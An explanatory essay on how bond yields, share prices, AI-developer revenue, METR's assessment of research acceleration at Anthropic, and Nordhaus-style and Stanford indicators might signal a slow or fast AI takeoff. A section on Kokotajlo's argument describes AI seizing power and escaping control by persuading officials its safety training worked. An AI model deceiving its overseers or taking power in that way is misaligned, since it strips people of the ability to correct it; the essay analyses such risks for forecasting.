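A takeoff would probably raise company profits, but it could still lower share prices. If dividends grow as fast as the economy and we ignore risk, a share's price divided by its yearly dividend is 1/(r − g), which equals 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g). With impatience (ρ) at 1 percent and γ at 2, the ratio is 33 when growth is 2 percent and 6 when growth is 15 percent, because higher interest rates make distant dividends worth less today. With γ at 1, the ratio is 100 at both growth rates. The chance of extinction would lower share prices further.

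Andrews and Farboodi found that the model releases had no lasting effect on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or on the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. This casts some doubt on their bond results, since news important enough to move the whole government bond market ought to affect Nvidia too. It also fits poorly with Caballero's explanation, which depends on shareholders getting richer.

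In Maresca's 2026 model, the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. This could hold share prices down even as expected profits grow. A takeoff might therefore show up as a widening gap between the returns on shares and bonds while interest rates stay low.

Economists can't observe the premium directly, so they have to estimate it from forecasts of future dividends, which would be least reliable just before a takeoff. Investors also demand a higher premium when they fear an ordinary crash, so a rise would be ambiguous even if economists could measure it well.

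### Slow or fast

Chow and colleagues say that their argument is the same for slow and fast takeoffs. A ten-year interest rate depends on how rich people expect to be in ten years, whatever the path. In principle, though, comparing bonds of different maturities would show the path they expect.

Suppose everyone knows that output will be about 4.2 times today's level in eight years. In the slow case, it grows by 2 percent a year for three years, doubles over the next four, and doubles again in the eighth. In the fast case, it grows by 2 percent a year for seven years and then rises 3.7-fold in the eighth. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth measured in logarithms, real rates today would be:

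| Bond matures in | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| 7 years | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| 8 years | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The difference is so large only because investors know the date. Suppose instead that they see a 30 percent chance of a takeoff, with its first one-year doubling equally likely to end at any time between 5 and 25 years from now. The ten-year rate would then be only about 0.2 percentage points higher if they expected a slow takeoff rather than a fast one. Ordinary news about inflation or deficits can move the rate that much.

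Bond prices can therefore help distinguish a widely expected transformation from no transformation, but they are almost useless for distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast one. The clearest warning would be a jump of several percentage points in five- to ten-year real interest rates in many countries at once, including countries with small deficits and little AI investment. Neither monetary policy nor government borrowing could easily explain such a jump. Its absence would be only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because investors may not learn of one until a developer announces what its systems can do.

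## Faster AI research before faster economic growth

By the time a new AI system affects the productivity statistics, its developer may already have much better systems. Suppose a developer uses a system internally for four months before selling it, customers take a year to start relying on it, and the productivity figures come out four months later. Those figures reflect AI that is 20 months old. If AI research went twice as fast as before during those 20 months, the developer's newest systems are ahead by as much progress as used to take 40 months.

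### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the decisive events could be over before output accelerates. He is concerned with the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This might happen when an AI system seizes power, or years earlier. His argument runs as follows:

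1. World output will accelerate because AI has become more capable. Kokotajlo thinks it unlikely that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, will speed up growth in the next twenty years or so.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also result from AI becoming more capable.
3. The two events may require different abilities, and each may follow those abilities after a different delay.
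4. The point of no return could therefore come years before output accelerates, or years after, and anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could still direct a political faction. New products also need factories, and established firms are hard to displace. To escape control, an AI system might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, despite objections from a small group of critics. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves and off the market.

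Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on its old trend and did not accelerate much until around 1850. This shows that power can shift dramatically without faster growth. But Kokotajlo also notes that colonialism quickly reshaped the world economy, so trade statistics would have shown much that total output did not.

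He also describes a case in which Christiano's criterion gives the wrong answer. A government builds an AI system that is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it changes the economy only gradually, so the takeoff looks slow in the growth figures, even though people lost control near the start.

The third step is the easiest to challenge. If one general system could both run a business and mislead a government, the two sets of abilities would arrive together, and only the delays would differ. Kokotajlo does not claim to know which delay is longer, and he concludes only that GDP is an unreliable guide.

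### Whether useful AI would earn money first

Kokotajlo argues that output accelerates only after AI has automated an unusually large share of tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that by then AI might well be able to cause a point of no return. He is answering the objection that some economic effects should come before catastrophic ones, because AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic.

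That figure may be too high. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent when AI does 12 percent of all work, and about 9 percent of all work needs no person. If firms adopted AI that quickly, faster output growth would be an earlier warning than Kokotajlo supposes.

AI companies' revenue should give a still earlier sign. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of the American economy, so it could grow several times over without much effect on GDP. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If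 Anthropic's revenue grew eightfold a year, it would equal a tenth of the American economy in less than two years.

The combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. The combined rate can therefore keep rising for a while even if neither company's own rate does. The test is whether Anthropic can keep growing as fast now that it is large.

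Useful AI earns money before it noticeably affects GDP, as long as developers sell it. Kokotajlo accepts a version of this point and considers the market value of leading AI projects a much better measure than world output. But neither revenue nor market value would give much warning if a developer kept its best systems for research.

### How AI research could feed on itself

AI can speed up AI research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting better ways to train models. Better training methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that a developer needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. The next model, trained with the same computation, is then more capable and better at research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen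 by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Whether this loop produces an explosion depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth becomes explosive if feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. The simplest case has one technology, with algorithmic efficiency A and research effort R:

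growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much of it. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates without any more people or chips if:

λ > β

The table shows how long successive doublings of A take if the first takes 12 months.

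| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

In the first row, A doubles so quickly that it becomes infinite after 41 months, which economists call a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out would slow the growth first.

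Davidson and colleagues' full model has many technologies, and progress in one can speed up research in another, as better chips do for software. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Loops too weak to cause an explosion separately can cause one together. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI, they add up the strengths of the loops, and the total has to exceed one. Software research might contribute 0.7, extra computing for research 0.2, and extra computing and data for training 0.2, for a total of 1.1.

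Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Because they assumed full automation of software research, the result does not predict when an explosion will begin. Six years is also long enough for the takeoff to be slow.

### What could hold research back

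AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes four weeks of human work and six weeks of experiments. If AI did the human work instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would be only 1.7 times as fast. The limit is less strict if better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. In a common formula that gives labour and computing equal weight, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research 3.2 times as fast.

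Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They suggest that developers give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This is more plausible in software than in research that needs physical experiments. A factory still has to make a better chip once it is designed, and patients still have to take a new drug. Software research could therefore get far ahead of other research before shortages of chips or electricity slowed it.

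The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost roughly halves, then stops falling until someone improves the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad abilities that raise economic output. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics. If those gains did not carry over to work such as running a hospital or managing a building site, AI research could accelerate for years while most of the economy did not. At first, this would look the same as the period before a fast takeoff.

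### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since the launch of AI coding agents.

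The threshold comes from three estimates. In recent years, research effort at AI developers and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort again, so each point has to raise it by about 15 percent (measured in logarithms). At 9 percent per point, research effort grows only 1.9-fold.

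These inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. With that figure, and research effort still tripling each year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which would mean AI research has already passed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth has not sped up in proportion, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

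A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. The index gains 6.5 points for each unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency, so at 9 percent per point the loop has a strength of about 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59. Efficiency then eventually grows at least 1/(1 − 0.59) = 2.4 times as fast as it would from growth in staff and research computing alone, but its growth doesn't keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace of AI research could therefore be the start of an explosion or most of the rise to a new, steady pace.

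### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and it employs the threshold estimate's lead author, Tom Cunningham.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

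METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

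When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

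Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR said much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either.

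*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) argues that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training computation. If each contributed half of past progress and computation kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and computing matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas have since become harder to find.

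Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to support her estimate. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May, it found the results to be weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Cotra's estimate also assumes that labour can make up for scarce computing. In the example of the ten-week project, no amount of AI labour could make research more than 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms are improving two or three times as fast, Anthropic does not currently face bottlenecks that severe. METR studied possible bottlenecks in more detail, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis.

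Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That would be a fast takeoff in capabilities. But Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that the loop was still too weak to compound. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, progress in 2027 should keep getting faster even without faster growth in staff and chips, but if the loop is still too weak, progress should settle at a steady pace.

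### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public statements changed quickly over three months. In August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's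 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

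The change of position is weaker evidence of a sudden speed-up than it appears. METR's estimate of 1.9 and the August estimate are both close to two, so a small revision or a different baseline could put Anthropic above or below the threshold. The policy also counts expected progress, so the company can meet the threshold before it has measured a doubling. But a company about to sell shares has reason to be careful about what it tells investors, so the statement is good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect AI to greatly speed up their research.

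### What outsiders can see

A few measures would show more directly whether AI research is feeding on itself, but most depend on what developers choose to disclose.

| Measure | Sign that the loop is getting stronger | What outsiders can see now |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per unit of research computing | Progress speeds up faster than the computing used for research | Little, because data on training computation since 2024 are scarce |
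| Split of research spending between people and computing | Spending on running AI researchers takes a growing share | Occasional company statements |
| Share of advances made by AI | AI finds more of the improvements that go into new models | Staff surveys and selected examples |
| Gap between internal and released models | Internal models pull further ahead | Very little until the company releases them or admits an assessor |
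| Abilities of released models | Scores rise faster with each release | Test results, after release |
| Revenue of AI developers | Growth speeds up | Company accounts and statements |

Research spending deserves more attention than it gets because, if a developer spends efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much research depends on it. Salaries once made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what developers spend on running AI for research. Under their most favourable estimate of how much better models improve AI labour, that spending would have to reach about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. Under their least favourable estimate, even 100 percent would fall slightly short. Both estimates rest on a 2023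 study and may be badly out of date, but a developer could reveal a lot by publishing this share every quarter.

Measuring the share of advances made by AI is harder, because someone has to decide who deserves the credit. If an engineer proposes an experiment and an AI agent writes the code, runs it and notices an unexpected result, the discovery belongs partly to both. Output counts are easier to collect but can mislead. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress.

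Tests of released models are the best sign that outsiders can observe. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that horizons had been doubling every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025. That raised the yearly increase from about 3.3-fold to tenfold. Such tests are becoming less useful as models become too capable for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

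Released models can also hide a change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing a single jump in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting acceleration. Adding recent internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A growing gap between internal and released models would matter even if research did not speed up, because the public would be judging AI by increasingly outdated systems. The gap could grow for harmless reasons, such as longer safety tests, so what a developer uses its internal models for matters as much as how long it delays their release. If a developer had its best system ready to sell but used most of its computing power to run that system on AI research, this would be much stronger evidence of an approaching fast takeoff than of gradual diffusion.

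Developers have good commercial reasons to keep these figures private, since details of what speeds up research would help their competitors. An outside assessor can publish a conclusion without the details, as METR did, but each investigation takes months and covers one company. If research moved at twice its old pace, the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic could bring as much progress as about five months did before.

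## Reading the indicators together

Any of these indicators can move for reasons unrelated to AI, and most can stay still while AI improves quickly. Checking several at once should help if they don't all fail for the same reason. The best-known attempt to do this is the economist William Nordhaus's set of tests for an approaching "economic singularity", which he drafted in 2015 and published in 2021.

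### Nordhaus's tests

By a singularity, Nordhaus meant a point after which better information technology makes growth accelerate without limit. As Nordhaus argued in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), cheap computing cannot do this by itself, because people also need food, energy and other things that computers don't supply. What matters is how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all labour. In his model, output Y comes from labour L and capital K, and technology multiplies the usefulness of each unit of capital by A:

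Y = F(A × K, L)

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth per person fades to zero. If it is above one, capital gradually takes over production and its share of income approaches 100 percent. Growth then approaches:

growth of Y = h + s × (Y/K) − δ

Here h is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at rate h, so growth keeps accelerating even though technology improves at a constant rate.

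Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although workers receive a vanishing share of income. In the late stages, the middle term of the equation doubles roughly every seven years, so output would double over four years long before it first doubled in one. Nordhaus's singularity is therefore a slow takeoff, and these are the signs he looked for in American data:

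| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital share rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
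| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Rising, though not for computers themselves | Positive |
| Statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth | No broad sign of it outside the IT industries | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He defined its arrival as growth above 20 percent a year, which happens in his simulation when the capital share passes 80 percent. At its recent pace, the actual capital share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same mark.

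The test results are more convincing than the dates. A takeoff would be a change of pace, and extending a straight line through past data cannot predict one. The data also end around 2015, before modern language models existed.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, thought the model had done even worse than Nordhaus reported, because the best estimates put the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 such estimates that supports Hanson. But Hanson noted that many other models of a singularity are possible. He called this one a good standard for future efforts and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better.

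Under Hanson's distinction, the failed tests count against one route to a singularity, in which ordinary investment in computers gradually displaces labour. They provide much less evidence about AI that speeds up its own development. Past estimates of the elasticity also come from decades when machines could not do most jobs. Trammell and Patel accept that production has always needed both capital and labour, but still expect sufficiently advanced AI to change that.

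The sixth test might also turn out differently now. Isabel Juniewicz and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that official figures understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. They think the error could reach 2 points by 2028. That could make strong growth look ordinary, but it could not hide growth of 19 percent.

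### The Stanford tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns Nordhaus's idea into a set of ratings that the Lab updates monthly. It keeps three of his tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information technology in capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because that is hard to estimate regularly and to interpret. It also drops unmeasured productivity growth because there is no regular series for it, though the Lab plans to add its own measure.

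The Lab also drops the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Companies might accumulate machines before output responds, which would raise the ratio, but once machines did most of the work, each would produce more and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equation supports the Lab's choice, since output per unit of capital rises in it, which means the ratio falls. He expected the ratio to rise because he adjusted capital for its improving quality.

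The Lab also adds output growth, real interest rates, energy use and a measure of how much of a product's price goes to capital throughout its supply chain. Interest rates are an awkward choice because the Lab assumes that a transformation would raise them, while Nordhaus wrote that they would fall to zero. But the return on capital rises in his equations.

The Lab rates each indicator by comparing it with simulated data. It fits a straight-line trend to the years up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how large departures from the trend are and how long they last. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has fluctuated around its 2010 level since. If the latest one-year average is higher than 95 percent of the simulations, the Lab calls it strong evidence of transformation. Between 80 and 95 percent is mild evidence,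 between 20 and 80 percent is neutral, and 20 percent or below is contradictory evidence.

These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth of electricity generation |
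| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity, TFP and energy consumption; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest such share in any industry |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. The May ratings in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) were almost the same, with seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. Only the interest rate rating changed, from neutral in the first version of *Tracking the economic singularity*.

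The Lab deliberately leaves out "more leading, speculative indicators", so its tracker doesn't measure the pace of AI research. Like Nordhaus's tests, the tracker is much better suited to detecting a slow takeoff than to warning of a fast one.

### Why the capital share scores high when growth does not

The capital share gets the top rating mainly because of the 2010 baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share was 38 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points every year since long before then. By 2026 it is 42.8 percent. If the simulated values centre on 38 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the actual share is 2.4 standard deviations above the centre and higher than 99 percent of the simulations, even though its trend hasn't changed. It would have crossed the line for strong evidence in about 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

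The capital share can pass its test just by continuing its long upward trend. Growth rates have no such trend, so productivity growth has to rise well above its past average. If that average is 2 percent and the one-year average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, productivity growth has to reach about 4.5 percent to count as strong evidence.

The Lab chose this baseline deliberately, so that persistent trends would count as evidence. That choice has some merit, because in Nordhaus's simulation the capital share climbs for decades before growth explodes, so a flat share would be a reason to doubt that his singularity was coming. But a share that was already rising before modern AI would probably have kept rising without it, which makes the likelihood ratio close to one. According to the Lab's notes, both indicators rated strong are continuing old upward trends. Rating each indicator again,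 against its old trend extended to the present, would show whether anything has sped up.

The capital share can also rise while output barely changes, if companies automate work that machines do only slightly cheaper than staff. Suppose a company's value added is $100 million a year, of which $60 million goes to staff and $40 million to capital. It replaces staff who cost $6 million with machines that cost $5.7 million. Capital's share rises from 40 to 46 percent, but the company produces no more than before.

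The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Nordhaus notes that some economists attribute a substantial part of the rise to housing or measurement errors. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) add in *Is Software Eating the World?* that a handful of AI developers account for most AI investment, so national figures may reflect those firms rather than the whole economy. They recommend calculating the trend separately for AI developers and everyone else. Cloud computing also distorts the industry figures. When a bank rents AI over the internet, the accounts usually treat the fee as a running cost, and the income from the computers is counted in the software industry. The bank's own capital share may therefore hardly move even if AI has taken over much of its work.

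### Tracing capital through the supply chain

The *network-adjusted capital share* deals with part of this problem. It is the fraction of a dollar spent on a product that eventually reaches the owners of capital, counting the product's suppliers, their suppliers and so on. The Lab defines it only in words, but it follows from a simple piece of accounting:

nᵢ = kᵢ + (a₁ᵢ × n₁) + (a₂ᵢ × n₂) + …

Here nᵢ is the network-adjusted share for industry i, kᵢ is the part of each dollar of its sales that goes directly to its own capital, and a₁ᵢ is the part it spends on products from industry 1. The rest goes to its workers. The purchases should include replacements for worn-out machines. Otherwise, a factory full of machines that people built by hand could score 100 percent.

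Take an economy with two industries. For each dollar of sales, robot makers pay 30 cents to workers, 30 cents to owners and 40 cents for metal. Metal producers pay 20 cents to workers, 50 cents to owners and 30 cents for robots to replace old ones. The two shares depend on each other:

n(robots) = 0.30 + 0.40 × n(metal)

n(metal) = 0.50 + 0.30 × n(robots)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives n(robots) = 0.50 + 0.12 × n(robots), so n(robots) is 0.50/0.88, or 57 percent. The table shows what happens if machines take over the workers' jobs and the owners receive what the workers used to earn.

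| Where people still work | Robots | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Both industries | 57% | 67% |
| Metal production only | 91% | 77% |
| Neither industry | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the robot factories have no staff, but 9 cents of every dollar spent on robots still goes to people who produce metal. To make twice as many robots, the economy would need twice as much metal and, with the same methods, twice as many metalworkers. In the third row, the economy could expand both industries without hiring anyone. Robots would make the metal for more robots, limited only by natural resources and how quickly the machines could copy themselves. If they doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years.

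That is why a value near 100 percent would matter so much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates from American supply-chain data that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, even with no other improvement in technology, if it concentrated on the industries needed to make more machines.

The actual figures are far from this. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, puts the share for American computers and electronics at a stable 50 percent or so. The Lab finds that share flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Machines have taken over many steps in making a computer, but people still do much of the work along the production chain.

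The network-adjusted share improves on the ordinary capital share by assigning the cloud company's capital income to the bank that rents the computers. It might also show a takeoff that the ordinary share would miss. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) explains how the ordinary share could fall even after machines could make machines. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend most of their money on things that have to come from a person, such as live concerts. Trammell, who wrote the essay and works on the tracker, thinks this probably won't keep labour's share high in the long run. But the network-adjusted share for electronics would reach 100 percent in either case.

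However, high prices can produce a false alarm. Suppose a chip sells for $1,000, of which $500 reaches workers along the supply chain. If a shortage pushes the price up to $5,000 and wages stay the same, capital's share rises from 50 to 90 percent, even though people are doing as much of the work as before. Checking whether hours of work per chip have fallen can help rule this out.

A low share would also be weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because AI could improve enormously through better software while people were still building its chips.

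### Combining the evidence

Reporting that half of the tracker's indicators point towards transformation can mislead, because some would do so by chance. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong rating, so we would expect two or three such ratings out of 12.

Six of 12 indicators above the line would still be unusual, since that would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Without the two indicators that are continuing old trends, four of the remaining 10 are above the line, which would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time.

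Those four are probably not independent either. Companies building data centres buy computers and software, use more electricity and borrow money, so a single investment boom could push up all four. In that case, they would add little to what capital expenditure already shows. The neutral ratings overlap too, since output growth, labour productivity and TFP all depend on the same output figures.

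A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n indicators have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 12 indicators with an average correlation of 0.4, the answer is 12/5.4, or about two.

The ratings also give only half of a likelihood ratio, because they show how unlikely a reading would be if nothing had changed but not how likely it would be in a takeoff. The Lab would therefore rate an unlikely reading as strong even if a takeoff made that reading hardly any more likely.

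This example adds two indicators to the earlier example of a quiet year, which used only productivity. The starting probabilities are still 60 percent for gradual diffusion, 20 percent for a slow takeoff that is under way by early 2027, and 20 percent for a fast takeoff that begins in 2028. All three indicators are quiet at the end of 2027. The table gives invented probabilities of this in each case, and the productivity figures are unchanged.

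| Finding for 2027 | Gradual diffusion | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows by less than 4% | 95% | 40% | 94% |
| AI assists with less than 10% of work hours | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Office industries do not speed up together | 90% | 35% | 88% |
| All three, if they were independent | 73% | 5% | 66% |
| All three, allowing for correlation | 76% | 22% | 69% |

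The fourth row multiplies the three probabilities above it. This is a mistake because the same delay could keep all three indicators quiet. If firms in a slow takeoff took longer than expected to reorganise around AI, then hours of use, industry figures and national productivity would all be lower than expected. Suppose that in a slow takeoff, the chance of few AI-assisted hours rises from 35 to 70 percent when productivity is quiet, and the chance of no shared acceleration rises to 80 percent when both are quiet. The joint probability is then 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 22 percent, more than four times the figure in the fourth row. The probabilities for the other two cases change much less because quiet data were already likely in those cases.

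The quiet year changes the starting probabilities as follows:

| | Gradual diffusion | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After, wrongly assuming independence | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| After, allowing for correlation | 71% | 7% | 22% |

The quiet year cuts the probability that a slow takeoff is already under way by about two-thirds. Treating the indicators as independent would cut it by more than nine-tenths and make such a takeoff seem almost impossible. The data do little to distinguish gradual diffusion from a fast takeoff, since gradual diffusion was three times as likely before the data came in and 3.3 times as likely afterwards. More indicators of the same kind would not help much, because they would mostly be quiet in both cases.

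This conclusion does not depend much on the invented numbers. Someone who expects firms and investors to see a fast takeoff coming might assume only a 50 percent chance that all three indicators would show nothing unusual beforehand. The probability of a fast takeoff would then fall to 17 percent, still close to where it started. The data would also provide little evidence for or against a slow takeoff that began in 2029, since its first visible effects would come later.

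Evidence about AI research can better separate the two remaining cases. Suppose outside assessors with access to a leading developer find at the end of 2027 that its research is still accelerating without faster growth in staff or chips. If the chance of this finding is 25 percent under gradual diffusion, 60 percent in a slow takeoff and 75 percent before a fast one, the probabilities of the three scenarios become 47, 11 and 42 percent. In this example, the finding nearly doubles the probability of a fast takeoff, which the three national economic indicators barely changed.
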